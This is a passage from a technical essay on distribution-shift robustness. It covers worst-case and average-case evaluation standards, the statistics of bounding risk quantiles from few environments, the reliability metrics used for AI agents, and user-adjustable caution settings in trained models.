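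Eastwood and colleagues replied that the gains had probably existed but did not show up in averages. As evidence, they cited the upper quantiles for cameras and molecules. In their results on five DomainBed datasets, EQRM's average gain over ERM is within Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's one-point margin (ERM 63.3%, EQRM 64.1%, CORAL 64.6%, as given earlier).

A higher average can hide a lower worst case, and DomainBed's own figures contain examples. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared their ERM with the best earlier results on four datasets, and ERM had the higher average on all of them. On VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, ERM averaged 77.4% and the earlier method 75.9%. But on its worst collection ERM scored 63.3%, compared with 67.6% for the earlier method. On PACS, the best earlier method there also beat ERM in the worst environment, by 0.6 points. ERM had the advantage of a larger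 network than most earlier work used, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the training method.

More results of this kind wouldn't settle the dispute, because each dataset that Eastwood and colleagues used has only four or six environments. If two methods were equally good, one of them would still win in all four environments with probability 1/8, or in all six with probability 1/32, by the coin-toss reasoning in the first section. Even winning in all four would therefore be weak evidence that a method is better.

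Each held-out environment also requires a new training run, so the four accuracies on PACS come from four different predictors and are not the risk profile of any single model. PACS's environments are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Nobody sampled these four styles from a population of styles, so it is unclear what "90% of environments" would mean.

### What a number of environments can support

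Suppose a developer has finished a predictor and tests it in m new environments, drawn independently from the same meta-distribution as the ones it will meet later. If we ignore ties and assume that each risk is known exactly, the next environment is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all m + 1 risks. The probability that it is harder than every environment tested so far is therefore

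1/(m + 1).

After tests at four hospitals, there is a 20% chance that the fifth will be the worst yet.

This probability is an average over all the samples of environments the developer might have drawn, and an unlucky sample can be much more misleading. A developer who wants confidence in the sample at hand can use the largest observed risk as an upper bound on the α-quantile. The bound fails only if all m risks fall below the true quantile, which happens with probability α^m. For 95% confidence, we need

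α^m ≤ 0.05, or m ≥ log 0.05 / log α.

This takes 29 environments for α = 0.9 and 299 for α = 0.99. The next table inverts the formula to give the highest quantile level that the largest of m risks bounds with 95% confidence.

| Environments tested | Chance that the next is the worst yet | Quantile level bounded |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 0.47 |
| 6 | 14% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.74 |
| 29 | 3.3% | 0.90 |
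| 48 | 2.0% | 0.94 |
| 299 | 0.3% | 0.99 |

Four environments are too few to bound the median with 95% confidence. The 48 test cameras in iWildCam support a claim about roughly 94% of cameras, so the 0.99-quantiles reported for them give little information about the hardest 1%.

The largest risk is often a very loose bound, because one bad environment determines it. The second-largest risk can serve instead, but bounding the 0.9-quantile then requires 46 environments.

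Choosing among predictors requires fewer extra environments than one might expect. If a developer tests 20 candidates in m environments and keeps the one with the lowest maximum risk, the probability that this maximum falls below the predictor's true α-quantile of risk is at most 20 × α^m. For the 0.9-quantile, 57 environments keep that probability below 5%. The bound behind EQRM required far more environments, partly because it covered every allowed predictor at once.

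All these numbers hold only for fresh environments. Risks in the training environments are usually lower than risks in new ones, and test environments become training environments once a developer uses them to revise the predictor. The environments must also come from the same distribution of environments. Random assignment of cameras makes this plausible for iWildCam. FMoW doesn't meet the condition, because its training images predate 2013 and its test images date from 2016 or later.

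### The largest of several noisy estimates

The formulas above treat each risk as known. In practice a benchmark estimates it from a limited number of records, and the largest estimate tends to be too high:

E[maxₑ R̂ₑ] ≥ maxₑ Rₑ,

where R̂ₑ is an unbiased estimate of Rₑ. The largest estimate is never below the estimate for the environment that is truly worst, and the latter is right on average.

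If a model has a true error rate of 20% at each of ten hospitals and the benchmark tests 100 patients at each, the standard error of each hospital's estimate is 4 percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 26% on average. With 1,000 patients per hospital, the highest will average about 22%.

This bias works against models with similar error rates everywhere, which the worst-case standard is supposed to favour. Suppose a second model has an error rate of 24% at one hospital and 5% at the other nine. Its highest estimate will average about 24%, because the estimates for the other hospitals will almost never exceed the estimate for the worst one. With 100 patients per hospital, the benchmark will therefore tend to rank this model ahead of the one above by worst-case error, although its true worst case is higher.

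Some iWildCam test cameras have only a few images. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) calls accuracy at the worst camera extremely brittle, since one mistake can determine it, and reports a filtered average over cameras instead. For FMoW, the standard evaluation leaves the region "Other" out of the worst-region score. Both decisions are reasonable, but they mean that a "worst case" covers only the groups kept in the evaluation.

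Yu and colleagues avoid the upward bias on three datasets, including Waterbirds, by using earlier experiments to fix the worst group in advance. The estimate for that group is then unbiased, though a new model may do worst on a different group. The estimate can also be noisy. Their CelebA test set has 180 images, so an accuracy of 50% would have a standard error of 3.7 points. A benchmark with more data could use half of each group's records to find a model's worst group and the other half to estimate the model's risk on that group.

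### Tuning by one standard and reporting another

Every method has settings that the researcher must choose, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty, and the rule for choosing them contains a standard of its own. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules. One picks the settings with the highest accuracy on pooled validation data from the training environments. Another leaves out each training environment in turn and averages the accuracies, which fits the average-case standard under a meta-distribution. The last uses validation data from the test environment, which a developer normally wouldn't have. The table gives average accuracy and, in brackets, the rank among the nine methods. (MMD, like CORAL, tries to make the features' distribution similar across environments.)

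| Method | Pooled validation | Leave one out | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 (3rd) | 63.8 (4th) | 68.9 (6th) |
| CORAL | 67.2 (1st) | 63.9 (3rd) | 69.1 (joint 3rd) |
| MMD | 66.8 (joint 4th) | 64.7 (1st) | 69.4 (1st) |
| IRM | 66.0 (8th) | 62.9 (6th) | 69.2 (2nd) |

IRM rises from eighth to second when methods are tuned using data from the test environment. Its average rises by 3.2 points, 2.6 of which come from Colored MNIST. On that dataset, as the previous section explained, models that use colour score better on validation data from the training environments. Most of the other gaps between methods are below a point, so some of the changes in rank may be noise.

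The mismatch matters more when the reported score is a worst case. In the CelebA results from the section on the worst case, selecting each method's version by worst-group accuracy instead of average accuracy raises worst-group accuracy from 37.8% to 41.1% for ERM and from 41.1% to 88.3% for group DRO. A researcher who tuned by average accuracy would have concluded that group DRO hardly improves on ERM.

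### Languages and kinds of work

Evaluations of language models involve the same choice on a larger scale. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested models on exam questions in 91 languages and ranked them by average accuracy, weighting every language equally. Gemini 3.5 Flash came first with 79.7%, but at least one other model did better in 36 languages. When the researchers resampled the questions to allow for noise, the difference was significant in only eight of them. With more than 20 rivals, one will often beat the leader in some language by luck, which is another example of the bias of the largest estimate.

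Each language has equal weight, so Ewe counts as much as Spanish. The benchmark also records 127 combinations of language and country, and averaging over those instead would give more weight to languages with questions from several countries.

The environments in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) are kinds of office work. The benchmark has 507 tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, in five domains, and each agent attempts every task 20 times. The table gives success rates in per cent for three agents. Regret here is the gap between an agent's success rate in a domain and the highest rate in that domain among all the agents tested.

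| Agent | Retail | Insurance | Booking | Bank IT | Consulting | Average | Lowest | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.7 | 65.8 | 50.0 | 70.6 | 66.2 | 66.5 | 50.0 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.3 | 62.7 | 68.1 | 65.3 | 54.6 | 65.4 | 54.6 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 67.7 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 59.1 | 57.5 | 61.9 | 57.5 | 14.6 |

Claude Opus 5 has the highest average, GPT-5.6-sol has the highest score in its worst domain, and GPT-5.4 has the smallest maximum regret. The single-domain scores have standard errors of about four points, so the ranking by worst-domain score is uncertain. But Opus 5's weakness in booking is real, since GPT-5.4 scores 18 points higher there, more than three times the standard error of the difference.

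Model rankings don't always depend on how scores are aggregated. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) compared several ranking schemes for models that turn text into numerical vectors. For French, German and Hindi, largely the same models ranked highest under every scheme.

### Prompts and repeated runs

A benchmark that asks each question in one wording gives that wording all the weight. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that most models were less accurate on paraphrases than on the original questions. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran 15 models on the same tests with three versions of the prompt. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, averaged 0.615 between versions. On average, about a fifth of model pairs changed order, mostly in the middle of the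 table, where scores were very close.

A benchmark's average score can be stable even when its results on individual prompts are not. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examined Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which one language model judges the responses of others. Three runs with identical settings gave total scores within 1.2 points of each other, but the verdict differed between two runs on an average of 21% of prompts. Such data can support a claim about the average but provide little support for one about the worst prompt.

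Agents also succeed on some attempts at a task and fail on others. If pᵢ is an agent's probability of success on task i, researchers report the average over tasks of one of three quantities:

- *pass@1*, the success rate on a single attempt: pᵢ.
- *pass@k*, the probability of at least one success in k attempts: 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k.
- *pass^k*, the probability that all k attempts succeed: pᵢ^k.

Pass^k is strict about repeated attempts at the same task, but it favours uneven performance across tasks, so it is not a worst-case standard over them. Suppose one agent has success probabilities of 1 and 0.2 on two tasks, and another has 0.65 on both. The second has the higher average (0.65 against 0.60) and does better on its worst task. But its pass^5 is only 0.12, against 0.50 for the first agent, because an agent is likely to succeed five times in a row only on a task it rarely fails.

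Cubing an agent's observed success rate gives a biased estimate of pass^3. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs, cubing 0.8 gives 0.51, but the unbiased estimate is 0.40, because only four of the ten possible sets of three runs consist entirely of successes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for pass@k. With C successes in N runs, it is one minus the fraction of all possible sets of k runs that come entirely from the N − C failures.

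The choice of standard changes how far apart agents appear. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran 19 models five times on 467 tasks that involve long chains of calls to other software. The gap between the best and worst models was 7 points by pass@5, 20.5 by the average and 44 by pass^5. In a simulation of equally good models, noise alone produced a pass^5 gap of about 7 points, so most of the 44-point gap is real. In Li and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 led Kimi-K3 by 9 points on a single attempt and by 30 when all 20 attempts had to succeed.

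A benchmark that grades tasks on a scale also sets a threshold for success. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), raising this threshold from 0.75 to 0.90 reversed the order of about 13% of the pairs in the pass^3 ranking.

A single recorded run can't show whether an agent succeeds reliably or got lucky. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 87 tasks five times with one agent, Sonnet. The agent succeeded at least once on 24 tasks but all five times on only 12. Which number a user needs depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. A programmer who can test each result and discard the failures may care most about pass@k, which measures whether at least one of k attempts succeeds, whereas an agent that issues refunds in a live system can't simply discard a failed attempt and try again.

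## Postponing the choice until deployment

The programmer and the company that issues refunds may use the same model, and its developer may never meet either of them. Singh and colleagues call this an institutional separation between the people who train a model and the people who use it. In their example, an engineer uses data from hospitals across Europe to train a model for medical software. The engineer doesn't know whether the doctors who use it will work in Europe, or how cautious they will want to be. If the engineer trains for the average or the worst case, the engineer makes a value judgement that belongs to the doctors. Asking the doctors first is often impractical, and a model built around one doctor's preferences may not suit another.

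### A model with a caution setting

Singh and colleagues propose a model h(x, λ) that takes the input x and a caution level λ between 0 and 1, which the user sets. At each λ, the model should minimize the CVaR at that level, which is the mean risk over the worst 1−λ fraction of environments. If the only predictors were A, B and C from the first section, the ideal model would use A for λ below 0.20, C for λ between 0.20 and 0.47, and B for λ above 0.47.

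A more general control would let users assign any weights to the environments. Singh and colleagues decided against this because such weights are hard to interpret and because a user could give extra weight to the environments where the model already does well.

A developer could also train a separate model for each of several caution levels. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) points out that tuning a robustness parameter this way requires a training run for every candidate value. A single model can share what it learns across settings. In one version, a second network takes λ as input and outputs the main network's parameters. For networks with several layers, Singh and colleagues add layers that rescale and shift the internal features by amounts that depend on λ.

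### Improving every setting at once

The simplest training objective is an average over caution levels,

E_{λ∼W}[CVaR_λ(h(·, λ))],

where W is a probability distribution over λ. If the model is flexible enough to be optimal at every λ, any W that covers all the levels leads to the same result. With a less flexible model, an improvement at one level can make another level worse, and W then determines which users the model serves best. Singh and colleagues argue that even a uniform W is a definite judgement about what users want, not a neutral way to express ignorance.

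They use dominance instead. One version of the model dominates another if its CVaR is no higher at any λ and lower at some λ. A version that nothing dominates is *C-Pareto optimal*, which extends Pareto efficiency to a continuous range of objectives. Let g_λ be the gradient of the CVaR at level λ with respect to the model's parameters. Each training step has two parts:

1. Find the W for which the average gradient v = E_{λ∼W}[g_λ] is shortest.
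2. Move the parameters a small distance in the direction −v.

This works because v·g_λ is at least ‖v‖² for every λ. If it were smaller for some λ, moving a little weight to that λ would make v shorter. A small enough step therefore lowers the CVaR at every level unless v is zero.

Suppose there are two caution levels, with gradients (5, 0) for the average case and (−2, 1) for the worst case. Equal weights give v = (1.5, 0.5). A small step of size η then lowers the average-case objective by about 7.5η but raises the worst-case one by about 2.5η. The shortest weighted average of the two gradients is (0.1, 0.7), with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Using it lowers both objectives by about 0.5η, so the average case improves more slowly but neither kind of user is made worse off.

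Training stops when no direction improves every level. Many different models can meet that condition, and the starting point influences which one training reaches. Training a model with limited capacity therefore still results in some compromise between cautious and less cautious users, even though nobody chose that compromise. The algorithm also searches only among Beta distributions, a two-parameter family. The proof requires any mixture of two candidate distributions to be a candidate too, but mixtures of Beta distributions are generally not Beta distributions, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

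### Does the risk bound apply to CVaR?

Singh and colleagues also bound the *excess risk*, the amount by which the CVaR at the user's chosen level exceeds the lowest achievable. The bound is for the simpler method with a fixed W. With n records from each environment, m sampled values of λ and a loss between 0 and M, the excess is at most

2M[√(L/(2n)) + √(L/(2m(1−q)(1−q^m)))]

with probability at least 1−δ. Here L = log(6/η) and η = (δ−q^m)/(1−q^m). The constant q is between 0 and 1, and is closer to 1 if W rarely produces values near the user's λ. For M = 1, δ = 0.05, q = 0.99 and n = m = 10,000, the bound is 0.34, of which 0.31 comes from sampling λ.

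The result assumes that the aggregation function is linear, so that the score of a sum of two risk profiles equals the sum of their scores. CVaR is linear only at λ = 0. At λ = 0.5, the profiles (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a CVaR of 1, but their sum, (1, 1), also has a CVaR of 1, not 2. The proof relies on linearity to conclude that the CVaR of the estimated risks is correct on average. Without linearity, this CVaR tends to be too high, as does the largest of several noisy estimates.

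This gap can be closed, because if the estimated risk in every environment is accurate to within ε, then so are the estimated CVaR and tilted risk. Bounding the errors in all environments at once adds only a logarithmic factor in the number of environments.

Two other gaps are more serious. The proof uses an inequality meant for a predictor fixed in advance, but this predictor was fitted to the data, so the bound has no term for the flexibility of the model class. The assumptions also don't require the model to change smoothly with λ. A very flexible model could be optimal at all m sampled levels and useless at the levels between them, where the user's choice will almost always fall. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the bound.

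The bound also covers only the known environments. For CVaR estimated from n independent draws, *Gen-DFL* (2025) gives an error bound proportional to 1/((1−λ)√n), which is looser at more cautious settings (higher λ). If each draw is a hospital, matching the average's bound at λ = 0.9 takes 100 times as many hospitals.

### Experiments with the caution setting

The main measure in the experiments is maximum regret over the user's preferences. For each λ, the researchers compared a model's CVaR with that of a model trained for that λ, then took the largest gap.

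| Training | Synthetic data | Bike rentals |
|---|---|---|
| Average case only | 6.18 | 4.81 |
| Worst case only | 2.01 | 0.66 |
| Caution setting, uniform W | – | 0.72 |
| Caution setting, adaptive W | 0.87 | 0.42 |

In a separate comparison on the synthetic data, the adaptive method scored 0.56 and a uniform W scored 0.94.

The gaps on the synthetic data are surprisingly large. In each environment, the outcome is linear in the input, with a slope equally likely to be near 1 or near −1. If the loss is squared error, a slope near 0 is close to the best choice at every λ, so the choice of standard should make little difference.

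The bike data are more informative. The task was to predict hourly rentals from the weather, training on the four seasons of one year and testing on those of the next. Worst-case training alone came fairly close to the new method. At high caution levels, the new method beat the models trained for those levels. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is because CVaR ignores the data from low-risk environments. With four equally weighted seasons, any λ of 0.75 or more puts all the weight on the worst season, whereas a model that covers every λ can also learn from training at other values of λ.

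They also made a version of Colored MNIST with ten training environments. Let e be the probability that a red digit has label 1. In seven of the environments e is at most 0.14, and in the other three it is 0.58, 0.70 and 0.99, so the correlation between colour and label is reversed in those three. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The last column, calculated from these accuracies, gives the largest shortfall across the test environments from the accuracy of the best classifier for each (100%, 75% and 100%).

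| Method | e = 0 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.1 | 59.2 | 28.3 | 71.7 |
| Group DRO | 54.1 | 64.5 | 75.5 | 45.9 |
| V-REx | 72.7 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 31.5 |
| Caution setting, adaptive W | 95.8 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 29.7 |

This comparison favours the new method, because its user sets λ to 0 in environments like the majority and close to 1 in the others. That gives the model information about the environment that the other methods don't get. A user with the same knowledge could keep two ordinary models, one trained with ERM for environments like the majority and one trained with group DRO for the others. The largest shortfall would then be 24.5 points, even counting the eight intermediate values of e that the researchers also tested. On this benchmark, letting the user choose seems to matter more than putting all the choices into one model.

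The method fails on the original Colored MNIST, where the test environment is not a mixture of the training environments. Even with λ at 1, its accuracy was 28.4%, about the same as ERM's. Adding V-REx's variance penalty, which was weighted more heavily as λ increased, raised accuracy to 71.4%.

### Sets of probabilities in place of one

Löhr and colleagues leave more of the decision until after training by separating two kinds of caution a user may have, one about rare, severe outcomes and the other about errors in the model's probabilities. To represent the second, their method replaces the forecast for each input with a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that are plausible given the training data.

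They build the set from the training examples that most resemble the new input, according to the network's internal features. Each example counts for more the closer it is, and these weights add up to the total evidence N. If p̂ is the weighted frequency of each outcome among the examples, the set is based on every distribution p with

KL(p̂‖p) ≤ log(1/α)/N,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and α is a plausibility level between 0 and 1. Suppose 10% of similar patients had a disease, and α = 0.05. With evidence worth 1,000 patients, the plausible risks run from about 8% to 12%. With evidence worth ten patients, they run from 0.2% to 45%.

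The forecast p then minimises

max_{q∈𝒬} E_{Y∼q}[max(ℓ(p, Y) − v, 0)],

where 𝒬 is the credal set and v is a threshold below which losses don't count. The user sets α and the share τ of worst losses to guard against, which is 1−λ in the notation used so far. The two parameters cover several familiar standards.

| τ | α | What the forecast minimises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | expected loss under the best estimate |
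| below 1 | 1 | CVaR under the best estimate |
| 1 | below 1 | worst expected loss over the credal set |
| close to 0 | below 1 | largest loss over all plausible outcomes |

As α approaches 0, the set grows to include every distribution, and the rule guards against the worst possible outcome whatever τ is. Changing either parameter requires recalculating v on held-out data, but not retraining the network.

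CVaR here applies to individual cases rather than environments, so a hospital where everybody receives slightly worse predictions might not count at all.

Löhr and colleagues tested the method on tissue images that they corrupted at five levels of severity. It matched or beat two other risk-averse methods on CVaR for τ = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2. Its mean loss was slightly higher under mild corruption and lower under severe corruption.

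A simulated driving task shows what the credal set adds. A short route through three hazardous cells is better than a detour on average, but about 27% of drives along it end in a crash. The program learns only from recorded drives. If each cell has a 10% chance of a crash, five recorded passes through each will include no crash about 21% of the time. A program that minimises CVaR using the observed frequencies then estimates the crash risk as zero and takes the short route. With a credal set, the program never crashed, however few passes were recorded. For the same reason, it would also avoid a harmless shortcut that nobody had tried.

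### Recognising the environment

Users wouldn't need to choose a standard if the model could identify its environment. At the two clinics from the earlier sections, it could then forecast each clinic's own disease rate, which is best under every standard.

In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) train a model to do this from unlabelled examples. Each training sequence comes from one environment, and the model predicts each label from the current input and the inputs before it. The method resembles the one Blanchard and colleagues used for blood cells, except that the model can attend to individual earlier examples instead of only a summary of them.

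With no earlier examples, the ideal model is in theory the same as ERM's. As examples accumulate, its average log loss falls to that of a model that is told the environment, provided the inputs contain all the relevant information about it. For the two clinics with equal weight, the loss would fall from 0.688 to 0.556. But a list of unlabelled patients with no recorded features contains no information about which clinic they attend, so the loss would stay at 0.688.

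The next table gives average accuracy in new environments, with accuracy in the worst environment in brackets. Camelyon17 has a single test hospital.

| Dataset | Environments | ERM | No examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | writers | 79.3 (59.0) | 78.7 (59.8) | 87.8 (70.6) |
| Rotated MNIST | rotation angles | 94.2 (80.8) | 93.6 (82.5) | 96.2 (88.8) |
| Camelyon17 | hospitals | 68.6 | 92.0 | 90.8 |
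| Tiny ImageNet-C | image corruptions | 31.8 (9.5) | 38.3 (18.8) | 39.2 (19.4) |

On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, 100 unlabelled examples raised both the average and the worst case by about ten points. On Camelyon17 and Tiny ImageNet-C, nearly all the improvement was there before the model had seen any unlabelled examples, so recognising the environment can't explain it. Training on sequences that mixed the environments worked just as well on those two datasets. Gupta and colleagues think training on sequences taught the network better features.

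Adaptation can also do harm. TENT, an older method, adjusts a model during use to make its predictions more confident. Its accuracy on Tiny ImageNet-C fell from 31.7% to 1.6% after 25 examples. Gupta and colleagues warn that a model might also adapt to a harmful correlation that happens to predict well in one environment. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) proposes testing whether the environment's data can help, and switching to an invariant predictor when the environment looks too unfamiliar.

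Labelled examples reveal more than unlabelled ones. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, study a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, trained on many regression tasks of varying difficulty. Given labelled examples from a new task, it makes predictions without changing its parameters. If the transformer is large enough and trained on enough tasks, it approximates the Bayesian mixture from universal prediction, taken here over all the tasks it might be facing.

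They prove that its error above the unavoidable noise shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2β/(2β+d)), where n is the number of examples, d is the number of inputs and β measures how smooth the true function is. With one input, ten times as many examples cut the bound by a factor of 4.6 for β = 1 and 7.7 for β = 4. Even a method given β in advance couldn't achieve a faster rate. Hard tasks in the training mixture therefore don't slow down learning on easy ones, whereas they could if one fixed predictor had to serve them all.

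The guarantee also holds when each kind of task is more or less common than it was in training, up to a set limit. Ma and colleagues note that it may fail if the network is too small, the training data are too few, the shift is too large or the new tasks are of a kind not seen in training. With few examples, the forecast still depends on how common each kind of task was in training, which is an average-case choice. *Entangled by Design* (2026) finds that such models rely on the wrong signal when a hidden common cause creates a false correlation in the labelled examples.

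### What the user has to know

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that users may struggle to choose a λ that matches their caution. λ is also hard to interpret because it depends on the developer's list of environments. With five equally weighted hospitals, λ = 0.8 corresponds to the risk at the worst one, but with 50 it corresponds to the average risk over the worst ten. A developer could instead show users the risk profile at several settings, as in the table for A, B and C, and let them pick a row.

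Users can still choose badly. If the hospital in the fifth environment leaves λ at 0, it gets predictor A and a 90% error rate. A wrong diagnosis also usually harms the patient, not the doctor or manager who picked the setting. A developer could limit the range of λ or set a cautious default, but would then be making part of the judgement that the method was meant to leave to users.

The developer still chooses the loss, the list of environments and whether to measure raw risk or regret. Singh and colleagues' control, λ, uses raw risk, so a doctor who raises it to protect neglected patients may mostly be fitting the model to the hospital with the noisiest data.
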